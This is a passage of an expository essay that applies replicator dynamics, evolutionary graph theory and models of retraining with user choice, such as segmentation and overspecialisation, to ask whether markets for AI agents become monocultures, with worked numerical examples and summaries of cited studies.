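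Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −0.8. The determinant is 0.488, and the three agents settle at a third of the market each. If a win is worth 0.8 and a loss is worth −1, the determinant is −0.488, and each near-monoculture lasts about 1.25 times as long as the one before. An observer who measured the effective number of variants during one of these periods would find it close to 1 and might conclude that the market had settled. A real market has a finite number of users, so one agent would eventually lose its last user at a low point. If that agent were scissors, paper would then beat rock and hold the whole market permanently.

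The zero case covers every contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) analyze such zero-sum games for any number of variants in one population. If there is an equilibrium with every variant in use, then from almost every starting point the shares return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. If there is no such equilibrium, the variants that appear in no equilibrium die out.

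The proof combines two facts. One is that a cloud of possible starting points, plotted by the logarithms of the ratios between shares, changes shape as it moves but never changes volume. It therefore can't shrink to a point. The other is that the distance between the shares and the equilibrium stays constant, if one measures it by

Σ x*_i ln(x*_i / x_i)

where x*_i are the equilibrium shares. This keeps every share away from zero. A cloud that can neither shrink nor escape has to keep coming back over its old ground.

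For rock, paper and scissors with equal stakes, the constant distance means that the product of the three shares never changes. The three fitnesses add up to zero and the average fitness is also zero, so the growth rates of the shares add up to zero. If a market starts at 50, 30 and 20 percent, the product is 0.03 and no agent can ever hold more than about 52 percent. If it starts at 90, 5 and 5 percent, each agent in turn reaches 90 percent. The same payoffs can therefore produce lasting diversity or a rotation of near-monocultures, depending only on the starting shares.

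Boone and Piliouras also add a fourth option, fork, which loses 10 to each of the others. Fork always dies out. If all four start with equal shares, the other three settle at a third each, but from some other starting shares they approach a permanent cycle.

These cycles do not persist when users switch in discrete steps. Under the linear step rule, the multipliers 1 + δf_i for the three shares average exactly 1, so their product is below 1 unless all three fitnesses are zero. The product of the shares therefore falls at every step, and the market drifts outward toward near-monoculture. Boone and Piliouras report the same outward drift for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. The same contest can therefore produce very different markets depending on whether users switch continuously or once a month.

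Recurrence can also persist when the payoffs change with the shares, as Skoulakis and colleagues show. In one of their examples, each strategy depends on a resource that shrinks when the strategy is heavily used and recovers when it isn't. They prove that the shares and resources together return close to their starting values, provided the changing game is equivalent to a larger zero-sum one.

### How common are cycles?

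In a zero-sum contest within one population, which variants can last depends mostly on which beat which. Biggar and Shames draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of every pair, then look for the group of variants that no arrow leaves and in which every variant can be reached from every other by following arrows. Any market that starts with all variants in use ends up near mixes of that group, however large or small the winning margins are. If there are no ties, the group has either one member, which beats all other variants, or at least three. *Preference graphs* (2025) suggests that such groups, rather than Nash equilibria, determine the long-run behaviour of the replicator equation more widely.

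If payoffs are random, a single winner becomes less likely as the number of variants grows. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) shows that the group of variants surviving at equilibrium has an odd number of members, and that every odd-sized group is equally likely, with probability 1/2^(n−1) for n variants. The probability that only one variant survives is therefore n/2^(n−1), which is 75 percent for three variants, 31 percent for five and 2 percent for ten. On average, half of the variants survive.

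But real contests aren't random. In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) point out that real competitive systems are mostly hierarchies, in which if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. They explain that if performance depends smoothly on traits, competitors with similar traits differ mainly in how far they have moved in the direction of improvement, so they can be ranked on a single scale. Cycles can persist where there is no such direction, as at an equilibrium in the middle of the range of traits.

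Rock-paper-scissors cycles are also rare in ecological data. According to *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, between 0 and 0.3 percent of species triplets in some experimental communities form such a cycle, and the species coexist anyway. So diversity doesn't require cycles, which are too rare to be a strong reason to expect it.

Agents that run on similar base models and differ by small adjustments look more like Cebra and Strang's similar competitors than their random ones, and this similarity would favour a hierarchy with a single winner. The ranking can still contain cycles, even in Go, which players have long thought has a clear order of strength. Cebra and Strang cite programs that beat superhuman Go systems but lose to human amateurs.

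Trading, bidding and negotiating agents compete head to head, but not all agents do. Someone who uses a coding agent loses nothing when a stranger's agent fixes a bug, so we can infer little about that market from the results on zero-sum games.

### When no variant dies out

A market can keep all its variants even if their shares never settle. Game theorists call a market permanent if every share eventually stays above some minimum, and the same minimum applies to any starting mix that includes all the variants. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe this roughly as protection against extinction from small, rare shocks. A permanent market has exactly one rest point with every variant in use. The shares may keep changing, but their long-run averages converge to that mix, so usage figures averaged over several years could reveal an equilibrium that no single month shows.

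Testing for permanence means asking what would happen to a variant that was nearly gone. A market with two agents is permanent if each would gain users when nearly everyone used the other. In the crowded market, K would have a fitness of 0.8 against J's 0.5 if everyone used J, and J would have 1.0 against K's 0.3 if everyone used K. Both would recover, so this market is permanent, whereas under network effects neither agent would recover.

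For more variants, Hofbauer and Sigmund give a sufficient condition. Take every rest point b at which at least one variant is missing. The market is permanent if there are positive weights p_i, the same for all these points, such that

Σ p_i f_i(b) > f̄(b)

At a rest point, every variant in use has exactly average fitness, so only the missing variants affect whether the condition holds. The condition therefore means that, on a weighted average, the missing variants would grow.

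In the rock-paper-scissors market, the agent that beats a monoculture can invade it, yet the market is permanent only if the determinant is positive. So knowing that some missing variant could return isn't always enough to show that all variants will persist. In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) work out when the signs of the missing variants' growth rates are enough and when their sizes matter too. They list every reduced set of variants that could persist without the others, and draw an arrow wherever missing variants could turn one set into another. If the arrows form no loops and at least one missing variant could enter each reduced set, all variants persist. When there is a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, the sizes of the growth rates also matter.

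Measuring whether a rarely used agent gains or loses users may be more useful than measuring its current share. A provider could test this by offering the agent to a small random group of users. The trial would have to reproduce the conditions the agent would face if it were rare in the whole market, including missing integrations and uncrowded servers.

A market can have permanence and still be a monoculture, because the minimum share that permanence guarantees can be very small. If crowding subtracts 0.21 times an agent's share instead of 0.5 times, K can always recover from near extinction, but the market settles with J at 97.6 percent and an effective number of variants of 1.05.

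## Users who differ, users who copy their neighbours, and small populations

Crowding keeps a market mixed by making agents worse as they gain users. Differences in what users want can also keep a market mixed, even when every agent's quality is fixed.

Suppose two new agents, A and B, serve two groups of users. Programmers, who make up 60 percent of the market, get a value of 1.0 a month from A and 0.8 from B. Lawyers, the other 40 percent, get 0.7 from A and 0.9 from B. If these values serve as fitness, the averages over all users are 0.88 for A and 0.84 for B, and the replicator equation predicts that A will take the whole market. A would go from half the market to 99 percent in about 115 months.

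But no user has the average needs. If programmers copy only programmers and lawyers copy only lawyers, each group has its own replicator equation. A leads by 0.2 among programmers and trails by 0.2 among lawyers, so each group goes from an even split to 99 percent using its favourite in 23 months. The market settles at 60/40, with an effective number of variants of 1.9. Users get an average value of 0.96, compared with 0.88 if everyone used A.

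This is segmentation, which can also arise when providers retrain on data from their users. Each group is still a monoculture, so the surviving agents can't outnumber the groups with different favourites, barring exact ties. The groups can be tasks instead of people, since one customer may use different models for different tasks.

### When the groups copy each other

Now suppose each user meets one random user a month, from either group, and switches with a probability equal to the difference in their results. A lawyer who gets 0.9 from B meets a programmer who gets 1.0 from A. The lawyer switches to A with probability 0.1, and after switching gets only 0.7.

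Programmers who use A never switch to B by mistake, because nobody gets more than 1.0. All programmers end up on A. After that, each lawyer on B moves to A at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 a month, and lawyers on A move back when they meet a lawyer who does better with B. The two flows balance when three quarters of lawyers use A, which gives A 90 percent of the market. If programmers made up two thirds of the market or more, A would take all of it.

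People also copy without comparing results at all, for instance when they install whatever a colleague mentions. Population geneticists have a model for this, in which two habitats favour different versions of a gene and migrants carry both versions back and forth. Akerman and Bürger (2013), in *The consequences of gene flow for local adaptation and differentiation*, study two genes at once. With a single gene, their equation for A's share p_k in group k is

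dp_k/dt = α_k p_k (1 − p_k) + m_k (p_other − p_k)

where α_k is A's lead over B in that group and m_k is the rate at which its members blindly copy the other group. Both agents survive if

|m₁/α₁ + m₂/α₂| < 1

Suppose users still judge quality within their own group, but also blindly copy a random person from the whole market m times a month. Lawyers then copy programmers at a rate of 0.6m, and programmers copy lawyers at a rate of 0.4m. The condition becomes m < 1.

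| Blind copies per user per month | A's share among programmers | A's share among lawyers | A's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 24% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 68% | 76% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The limit of 1 is the product of the two groups' gaps (0.2 × 0.2) divided by A's average lead of 0.04. So the average matters only when there is a lot of mixing. If there were as many programmers as lawyers, A and B would have the same average value, and both would survive any amount of blind copying.

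Less copying between groups usually helps the weaker agent, though *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) points out that diversity can also disappear when one group becomes more closed. If programmers stop copying lawyers while lawyers keep copying programmers, the limit on m falls from 1 to a third. At 0.5 blind copies a month, A's share then rises from 76 to 100 percent.

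Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, models people who interact with everyone but copy only those with the same payoffs. In two kinds of game where payoffs depend on other people's choices, even groups whose payoffs differ only slightly can settle on opposite options.

### Choosing afresh, with noise

Suppose now that all users have the same needs and A is worth 0.2 more than B. Under the logit rule that Sandholm contrasts with imitation, a user's sensitivity is the inverse of the noise level η. With a sensitivity of 5, the ratio of A's share to B's is exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, so the market settles at 73% A and 27% B. It stays there because each user compares the agents afresh and ignores what others use.

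When users copy one another, a market that starts evenly split reaches 73/27 in A's favour after five months, 88/12 after ten and 99/1 after 23. The gap grows because each user who switches to A becomes another person to copy.

Noise protects B only if users judge the same gap of 0.2, with the same noise, each time they choose. If they instead add up each agent's results over all past months and apply the logit rule to the totals, the gap grows every month, and A reaches 99 percent in under five months. This is the exponential form of multiplicative weights again.

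If the noise reflects users' uncertainty about which agent is better, benchmarks and experience should make them more sensitive, and a sensitivity of 25 would give A more than 99 percent. Lasting differences in taste would remain, but a market with such differences is a case of users with different needs.

Under the logit rule, if B's provider releases the same agent under a second name, A's share falls from 73 to 58 percent, even though users have no new choice. This could mislead anyone who counts variants. Under imitation, splitting B's users between two names does not change A's share.

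### Copying neighbours

People mostly copy people they know. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) models a very large network where each user has the same number of contacts, k, and can copy only those contacts. In one version, which biologists call death-birth updating, a random user drops their agent and adopts a contact's, with fitter agents more likely to be picked. In the model, quality only weakly influences each choice.

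Copying among contacts creates clusters. An agent with market share x makes up, on average, a fraction

((k − 2)x + 1) / (k − 1)

of its own users' contacts. With three contacts each, an agent that holds 10 percent of the market makes up 55 percent of the contacts of its users. Ohtsuki and Nowak derive this by keeping track of pairs of neighbours and ignoring any influence from further away. Because quality matters only weakly, the clusters form long before the overall shares have changed much. The result is the replicator equation with one extra term:

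dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i + g_i − f̄)

The term g_i describes local competition between neighbouring agents, and its share-weighted average is zero.

If quality is fixed, g_i is proportional to f_i − f̄, so the equation is the ordinary replicator equation running at a different speed. A can win over only those users of B who know a user of A, and clustering reduces such contacts to a fraction (k − 2)/(k − 1) of their number in a well-mixed population, where k is the number of contacts each user has. The weaker agent still disappears, but the takeover lasts twice as long with three contacts each and about an eighth longer with ten.

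A network can change the outcome if an agent's value depends on which agents its user's contacts have. Suppose one agent reports the bugs it finds to its user's contacts, at a cost c to its user and a benefit b to the contact for each contact it informs. A rival reports nothing. In a well-mixed population, the rival always wins. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that on the network the reporting agent takes over if b/c is greater than k, because its users tend to have contacts whose agents report bugs to them. With some other payoffs, each agent keeps half the market, although one of them would win if users mixed freely. The network also stabilises one of their rock-paper-scissors games, in which the swings would otherwise grow.

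These results depend on who initiates a switch between agents. If users of successful agents get random contacts to adopt them (birth-death updating), the agent that reports nothing wins on the network too.

### Luck in small populations

Chance averages out in a very large population, but it may not in a company with 100 users. The standard model for small populations is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. At each step, one user passes on their agent with a probability proportional to the agent's fitness, and a randomly chosen user adopts it.

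Suppose a newcomer starts with one user out of N and is r times as fit as the incumbent. The number of its users, n, can go up or down by one at each step, and a step down is always 1/r times as likely as a step up. It follows that the average value of r^(−n) never changes. It starts at 1/r. It ends at r^(−N) if the newcomer takes over, which happens with some probability ρ, and at 1 if the newcomer dies out. Therefore

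1/r = ρ r^(−N) + (1 − ρ)

and solving for ρ gives the fixation probability,

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

An agent that is 10 percent better and starts with one user in 100 takes over only about 9 percent of the time. In the replicator equation, it would always win. The probability is still about 9 percent if it starts with one user in a million. Starting with more users improves its chances. With 10 of the 100 users it wins 61 percent of the time, and with 25 it wins 91 percent of the time. Nearly all of a better agent's risk of dying out by chance comes while it has only a handful of users.

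An equally good newcomer takes over with probability 1/N, or 1 percent here. One that is 10 percent worse has a chance of about three in a million.

A population also ends in monoculture when its agents are equally good, because shares drift up and down at random and nobody can copy an agent that has lost its last user. Each agent's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share. *Maintaining diversity in structured populations* (Brewster, Svoboda and colleagues, 2025) starts with N users who all have different but equally good agents. In a well-mixed population, it takes N(N − 1) steps on average until only one agent is left. If each user reconsiders about once a month, there are N steps a month, so monoculture takes N − 1 months on average. That is a little over two years for a team of 30, about eight years for 100 users, and more than 80,000 years for a million.

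Drift could therefore easily explain why a whole team uses the same agent, but not why a whole country does, at least if people mix freely. A monoculture alone doesn't prove that selection produced it. An experiment needs a control group without selection, which Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had. Outside the laboratory, comparing many separate teams would help. Drift would leave different teams with different agents, so the market as a whole could stay diverse, whereas strong selection would leave most teams with the same one.

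Chance can even destroy a mix that the replicator equation predicts is stable. *Anchored Network Users* (Lim and Wittek, 2018) models people who choose between two wireless networks, one of which slows down as more people join. The replicator equation predicts a lasting split. But if users sometimes misjudge and copy someone who is worse off, everyone eventually ends up on the same network and stays there. In a large population this could take an extremely long time, since crowding keeps pushing the shares back toward the split. One user on each network who never switches is enough to keep both networks in use, and the most likely split is then close to the predicted one. Lim and Wittek suggest that operators could pay for such users.

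### Luck on networks

Evolutionary graph theory puts the Moran process on a network. If users pass their agents on to random contacts, and everyone is equally likely to be the one who adopts, the network doesn't change a new agent's chance of taking over. The 10 percent better agent takes over 9 percent of the time on a ring or a grid, just as in a well-mixed group.

Other networks do change the odds. In a large star, where everyone is connected only to one central person, the same agent takes over about 17 percent of the time. If one person is influenced by nobody and their choices eventually reach everyone else, a new agent can take over only if it starts with that person, so its chance is 1/N however good it is.

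Superstars are the networks that most strongly favour better agents. *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (2013) corrects an earlier formula for them but confirms that they can make any better newcomer almost certain to take over. A newcomer that is twice as fit takes over 99.5 percent of the time on one large superstar, compared with 50 percent in a large well-mixed population. But EvoLudo's educational web page *Evolutionary graph theory* notes that the average time to takeover grows without limit as this effect gets stronger.

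All of this assumes that users pass agents on. It is more natural to assume that a user gets fed up with an agent and looks to their neighbours for another. This is called death-birth updating, and it reverses many of the results. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, calculated the odds that a newcomer takes over on many small random networks. When users passed agents on, almost every network helped better newcomers and hurt worse ones. When users looked to their neighbours for a replacement, almost every network did the opposite, and none of those with up to 14 users strengthened selection.

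The star shows why. Everyone on the rim can copy only the central person, so they take that person's agent whether it is good or not. Only the central person has a choice. Hindersin and Traulsen add that on most networks the odds are close to those in a well-mixed population, so the effect may often be small.

Networks have a much larger effect on how long equally good agents coexist. For a ring of 100 users making monthly decisions, Brewster and colleagues' formula gives about 139 years to monoculture, compared with eight years in a well-mixed group. Agents can coexist even longer in two tightly knit groups joined by a long chain of people, if users look around for a replacement. Each group settles on its own agent, and an agent that arrives along the chain rarely gets established in the other group. Under the same rule, a star is among the fastest networks to reach monoculture. The time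 grows roughly as N log N steps, which means months for 100 users.

A network can lose most of its variants early and then keep the last two for a long time, so the time to monoculture doesn't show how quickly variants disappear along the way. Brewster and colleagues joined two star networks at their centres and let users pass agents on. The double star took longer than a single star to reach monoculture, but it lost variants faster at first.

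### Which departures protect diversity

The test for permanence also works here: whether an agent that had almost disappeared would gain users again. With fixed quality, such an agent would regain users under only a few of these departures from the well-mixed model.

| Effect on diversity | Departure |
|---|---|
| Protects it | Groups with different favourites that don't copy each other too much; noisy choice among all agents, made afresh each time; a few users who never switch |
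| Only slows its loss | The same few contacts for everyone; for equally good agents, a ring or two groups joined by a long chain |
| Hastens its loss | Drift in small populations; many people copying one central person; copying people who have different needs |

Copying people with different needs is in the last row because it undermines segmentation, though the weaker agent may keep some users, as B kept 10 percent of the market above. Drift speeds up the loss of diversity when agents are about equally good, but it also eliminates most of the better new agents before they can spread. A small population may therefore reach monoculture sooner and still end up with the worse agent.

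## Models of agents that retrain on the users they attract

When programmers and lawyers chose between two agents, the agents stayed fixed and only the users switched. But many providers retrain their agents on data from their users. Each user who switches then changes what both providers learn, which changes the fitness of both agents and makes other users switch. Because every retraining also produces a new variant, tracking each provider's share of users is easier here than tracking each variant's.

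Suppose there are equal numbers of programmers and lawyers, who differ only in how much explanation they want with an answer. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a full account), programmers want 0 and lawyers want 1. Providers Y and Z each pick one setting for all their users, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that setting and the one they want. When a provider retrains, it moves its setting to the average of what its current users want, which minimises their average loss.

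Y starts with 55 percent of the programmers and 45 percent of the lawyers, and Z has the rest. Y's setting is therefore 0.45 and Z's is 0.55. A programmer has a loss of 0.20 with Y and 0.30 with Z, so programmers start moving to Y, and lawyers start moving to Z for the same reason. If users follow the exponential form of multiplicative weights, with fitness equal to minus the loss and steps of length 1, the market develops like this:

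| Round | Programmers using Y (and lawyers using Z) | Y's setting | Z's setting | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.224 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.099 |
| 9 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.009 |

Y and Z each have half the market in every round, so the effective number of providers is always 2. Market shares therefore don't reflect the change in their agents, which are almost identical at the start and have opposite settings at the end.

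### Why the market segments

In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analyse this loop for any number of providers and at least as many user groups. If the groups are kinds of task, a language model good at creative writing and another good at homework questions may each receive more and more of the prompts they already handle well.

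In their main example, users follow the same rule as the programmers and lawyers:

new α_ij ∝ α_ij exp(−γ R_i(θ_j))

Here α_ij is the fraction of group i that uses provider j, θ_j is the provider's settings, and γ controls how fast users respond. R_i(θ_j) is the risk, or average loss, of group i with provider j. Providers use gradient descent to gradually reduce the average loss of their current users, without knowing which group a user belongs to.

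The central quantity is the total risk,

R_total = Σ β_i α_ij R_i(θ_j)

where the sum runs over all groups and providers and β_i is the size of group i, which never changes. Total risk never rises. The reason is that the same sum can be added up by group or by provider. When users move, they lower their own group's average loss at the current settings. When a provider retrains, it lowers the average loss of its current users. Neither step can increase the total, so this market can't go round in circles like the rock-paper-scissors markets. Some people can still end up worse off along the way. A lawyer who is still using Y in round 6 has a loss of 0.79, up from 0.30 at the start.

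Total risk also explains why groups don't stay split between providers. In the example, if Y has a fraction a of the programmers and Z has the same fraction of the lawyers, the average loss after retraining is a(1 − a). This loss is highest when each group is evenly split and zero when each group is entirely with one provider.

The arch shape holds beyond this example. For any fixed settings, total risk is a straight-line function of how users divide themselves among providers. Providers that retrain fully pick whichever settings give the lowest total for the current division, so the resulting curve follows the lowest of many straight lines. Such a curve is concave, meaning it can only bend downward. Total risk can therefore fall from any point between the ends of an arch, and a small disturbance is enough to send the market toward one end, unless the arch is completely flat there.

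With many groups, the state of the market is a table with one row per group and one column per provider, where each row adds up to 1. At a corner of the space of such tables, each row has a single 1, so each group relies on one provider and the market is "segmented". Dean and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium must be either segmented or "balanced". In a balanced market, a group can remain split, but only among providers that all give it the best service any model could. Arbitrarily small changes in users' needs can destabilise any balanced state.

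A segmented market in which every provider has users is stable if each group strictly prefers its own provider once everyone has retrained. Several segmentations can be stable, and some are much worse than others. Suppose three groups with 45, 45 and 10 percent of users want settings of 0, 1 and 5. If the two large groups share a provider, the average loss is 0.225. If the small group shares a provider with the group that wants 1, the average loss is 1.31, nearly six times as high, but no group would gain by switching. Which segmentation the market reaches depends on where it starts.

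Dean and colleagues also simulated the loop using data from the 2018 California census, with simulated choices of provider. Three providers predicted people's commuting times with linear models, and the users belonged to six racial groups, each making up between 1.2 and 61 percent of the population. Each group started out spread almost evenly across the providers and ended up with just one.

Segmentation still allows a lot of concentration. In this simulation, whichever provider gets the largest group has at least 61 percent of users, so the effective number of providers is at most about 2.2. If that group made up 99 percent of the population, the limit would be 1.02.

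### One provider for everyone

At a corner, each group relies on one provider, but all the groups can rely on the same one. With six groups and three providers, there are 729 corners. All three providers have users at 540 of them, two do at 186, and at the remaining 3 a single provider has the whole market, which is a monoculture.

Dean and colleagues' definition of segmentation includes these three corners, but their proof of stability doesn't cover them because it requires every provider to have at least one group. A provider with no users has no average loss to reduce, so the model doesn't determine what its agent will be like.

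Whether a monoculture lasts therefore depends on the rival that has no users. Suppose Y has all the programmers and lawyers, its setting is 0.5, and everyone has a loss of 0.25. One programmer in a thousand then tries Z. If Z retrains fully on these users before they leave, its setting becomes 0, their loss falls to zero, and about 25 rounds later half of all programmers are using Z. But if Z's setting stays at 2, a programmer who tries it has a loss of 4 and a lawyer has a loss of 1, so they all go back to Y.

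The model assumes that providers retrain on the exact average needs of their users, so they learn as much from ten users as from ten million. This makes it easy for small rivals to compete, and it omits one of the most common arguments for monoculture, that the provider with the most users has the most data and therefore the best agent. If a shortage of data added a loss of 10 divided by the number of users, Z would need more than 40 programmers at once to beat Y, and if the loss were 10,000 divided by the number of users, Z would need more than 40,000.

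The model gives a reason why two providers with the same agent would drift apart. Dean and colleagues consider a provider that splits into two identical copies, each serving half of every group. Unless all its users already had the best possible service, the new state is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to a lower total risk. In a simulation with 50 groups, repeated splits lowered total risk but left some groups with worse service than before.

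Retraining doesn't lead agents to specialise in different things if all users want the same thing. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) studies learners that concentrate on the conditions under which they win, and finds that they specialise in different things only if conditions vary. If there is one kind of condition, they all specialise in it.

With identical users, the loop can even produce a monoculture. In one example from Dean and colleagues, one provider already has the ideal setting, while the other is slightly off and retrains slowly. The gap in loss between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the better provider's accumulated lead. It ends up with all the users, although by then the two agents are practically the same. The takeover would be very slow. If the gap is 0.2/t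 and users follow multiplicative weights from an even split, the leader has 82 percent of users after a thousand rounds and needs more than five billion rounds to reach 99 percent.

### Loyal users and narrow providers

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who don't always pick the provider that is best for them. A fraction τ of choices follows a fixed inherent preference, such as habit or brand loyalty, and the rest go to whichever provider has the lowest loss for that user. Users arrive one at a time, and the provider each one chooses then takes a small gradient step.

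Loyalty guarantees each provider a minimum market share. If a fifth of users prefer a provider and τ is 0.5, that provider keeps at least 10 percent of the market however bad its agent gets. Complete market monoculture is therefore impossible in this model unless everyone prefers the same provider or loyalty has no effect.

Narang and colleagues judge a provider by how well its model would serve the whole population, including people who never use it. They prove that for any τ of at least one half, there are markets where some provider ends up arbitrarily bad by this standard, even though a single model could serve the whole population with low loss. They call this overspecialisation. The provider gets no data from other kinds of users, so it can't learn to serve them, and they stay away because it serves them badly.

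The proof uses two groups of users and two providers. In a numerical example, every user has a number x and wants a prediction from it. The correct prediction is 9x for 1 percent of users (the niche) and −x for everyone else. Each provider can only multiply x by a single slope. If x has mean zero and variance one, a group's loss is the squared difference between its provider's slope and the correct slope for that group. The niche is loyal to provider N and everyone else to provider M.

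N ends up with a slope of 9 and M with a slope of −1. Over the whole population, N's average loss would be 99 and M's would be 1. The best single slope, −0.9, has an average loss of 0.99. With a smaller niche and a more extreme right answer, N's loss can grow without limit while the best possible loss stays small.

But every user in this market has zero loss, because each is with a provider whose slope is exactly right for them. N's poor average would matter if M shut down, or if N's own users started to need something else. The example is also very close to a market monoculture, because M has 99 percent of users.

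If τ is below one half, the outcome can depend on where the providers start. The same example then has another resting point, where all users who choose by quality use the provider that the other group is loyal to.

Narang and colleagues also tested for overspecialisation in less artificial settings, using simulations with census records, film ratings and product reviews. The simulations had five providers, or nine for the reviews. The researchers invented the users' loyalties by grouping similar people together or, for the reviews, by product category. In one run with a τ of 0.3, the narrowest provider correctly answered only about 47 percent of yes-or-no questions about people's employment across the whole population, slightly worse than random guessing. A model trained on everyone answered about 79 percent correctly.

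### Learning from rivals' outputs

A provider can escape this trap by training on rival models' answers along with its own users' data. Narang and colleagues propose a procedure called probing, in which the provider collects questions typical of the whole population and records how rival models answer them. Developers of language models already do something similar, called distillation. For example, the Alpaca model was trained on text that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated.

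Probing helps only if the borrowed answers are good. If most rivals have good models, the provider can take the median of their answers without knowing which ones to trust. If it knows who the market leader is, it can copy the leader. If it knows which provider each kind of user prefers, it can send each question to the relevant specialist. It can then build a good general model even if none of its rivals has one.

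In the simulations where the provider asked specialists, its accuracy on the employment questions rose from about 60 to 78 percent, one point short of a model trained on everyone. Its squared error on film ratings fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. In a separate test on the employment data, which cover 38,221 people, about 50 answers from specialists were enough to reach 78 percent.

Probing makes the providers more alike in the niche example. Suppose N copies M's answers and gives them a weight of 0.1, ten times the weight of N's own users, who make up 1 percent of the population. N's slope falls from 9 to −0.09, much closer to M's −1, and its average loss over the whole population falls from 99 to about 1.6. But the loss of N's own users rises from 0 to about 83, and they have no better option, since M would give them a loss of 100.

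So N makes its model much worse for its own users while improving it for people who don't use it. Narang and colleagues say that a provider that cares most about its existing users may prefer a smaller weight. The harm is so large here because a single slope can't fit both groups. A model that could identify niche users could learn M's answers without losing its own.

The simulations don't measure how similar the providers become. When two providers probed at the same time, their accuracies on the employment questions rose from about 60 and 66 percent to 78 and 79 percent. On yes-or-no questions, two models with the starting accuracies can disagree on 6 to 74 percent of cases, and two with the final accuracies on 1 to 43 percent. The providers may therefore have become much more alike, but because these ranges overlap, the accuracies don't prove it.

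Copying a market leader is probably worse for diversity than asking several specialists, because every copier also picks up the leader's mistakes. Loyal users would keep the copiers in business, so a market could become a behavioural monoculture while having as many providers as before.

### Selection among user groups

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) also combines retraining with the replicator equation, but applies the equation to the shares of user groups rather than agents. Groups grow when they get accurate predictions, for instance because satisfied users invite their friends, and shrink when they get poor ones. Because the model has only one provider, it can't show whether one agent displaces another. The model is relevant here because segmentation depends on having different kinds of users, and a provider may drive some of them away.

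If the provider trains its model only once, each group's accuracy is fixed. The group with the highest accuracy then takes over the user base, as the best agent does under fixed fitness. The provider's overall accuracy rises, but only because the people it served badly have left.

Retraining doesn't necessarily keep the other groups from leaving. Suppose the provider can choose between two models. One is right 90 percent of the time for group A and 70 percent for group B, and the other does the reverse. If A makes up 55 percent of users, the model that favours A has the higher overall accuracy, so the provider picks it. A grows, B shrinks, and eventually only A is left. If B had started with 55 percent, only B would be left.

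Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the provider always deploys the model that is most accurate for its current users, only one group survives at any stable equilibrium. Equilibria with more than one group can exist, but the slightest disturbance pushes the market away from them.

The proof mirrors the one for segmentation. The overall accuracy of any fixed model changes linearly with the mix of groups. The best available accuracy at each mix is the highest of these lines, so it bends upward and peaks at the corners. In this model, by Saig and Rosenfeld, groups compete for shares of one provider's user base, and a corner contains a single group. Dean and colleagues instead keep every group at its original size and let it choose a provider, so many groups and several providers can coexist at a corner.

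Real training methods maximise accuracy only indirectly, many by minimising a proxy loss, which is a smoother substitute for the number of errors. This can allow both groups to survive. Saig and Rosenfeld use the support vector machine, a standard classifier whose proxy loss can bias it against whichever answer is rarer in the training data. If "yes" is rare in one group and "no" is rare in the other, the two biases cancel when the groups are equally large. If one group grows, a bias returns that hurts that group more, so it shrinks back. This coexistence is stable and gives both groups better predictions than either would get alone.

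The strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple, can also change the outcome. In one of their examples, the groups can't stably coexist at a strength of 10, but they can at 100. At 1,000, coexistence is stable, but so is the survival of either group alone.

Memorising the training data can have a similar effect. Saig and Rosenfeld consider a model that answers each question by copying the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong. In each of two groups, 80 percent of cases belong to a common class, where a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the rest to a rare class, where all the labels are correct. The common class of one group is the rare class of the other.

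With these numbers, a model trained only on group A is right for 74.4 percent of A's cases but 80 percent of B's. B would therefore grow back from near extinction, and so would A if their roles were reversed. The groups settle at equal sizes, where accuracy is 73.1 percent for both. That is lower than the 74.4 percent a group would get on its own, so stable coexistence doesn't always benefit users.

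Two experiments with image classifiers also show that stability and accuracy can come apart:

- **CIFAR-10** is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. One group had the original photographs and the other had mirror images of them. With only one group present, the network was 92.6 percent accurate. With both groups in equal numbers, it was 93.5 percent accurate, but this mix was unstable. In a simulation, the provider could stabilise it by training as if a group that had grown to 60 percent had only 40.
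- **MNIST** is a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and a fifth of the labels for each group's common digits were wrong. The network largely memorised its training data. The groups coexisted stably, with an accuracy of 80.4 percent out of a possible 84.

In both experiments, the networks were real, but a replicator equation stood in for the users.

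### From simple predictors to general-purpose agents

The three models answer different questions, and only two of them are about competition between providers.

| | What gains or loses share | What retrains | What counts as diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Providers, within each user group | Every provider, on its current users | Different groups relying on different providers |
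| Narang and colleagues | Providers, with some users loyal whatever the quality | Every provider, on its current users and sometimes on rivals' answers | Providers with different models, which can be a sign of overspecialisation |
| Saig and Rosenfeld | User groups | One provider's model, on the current mix of groups | More than one group still using the provider |

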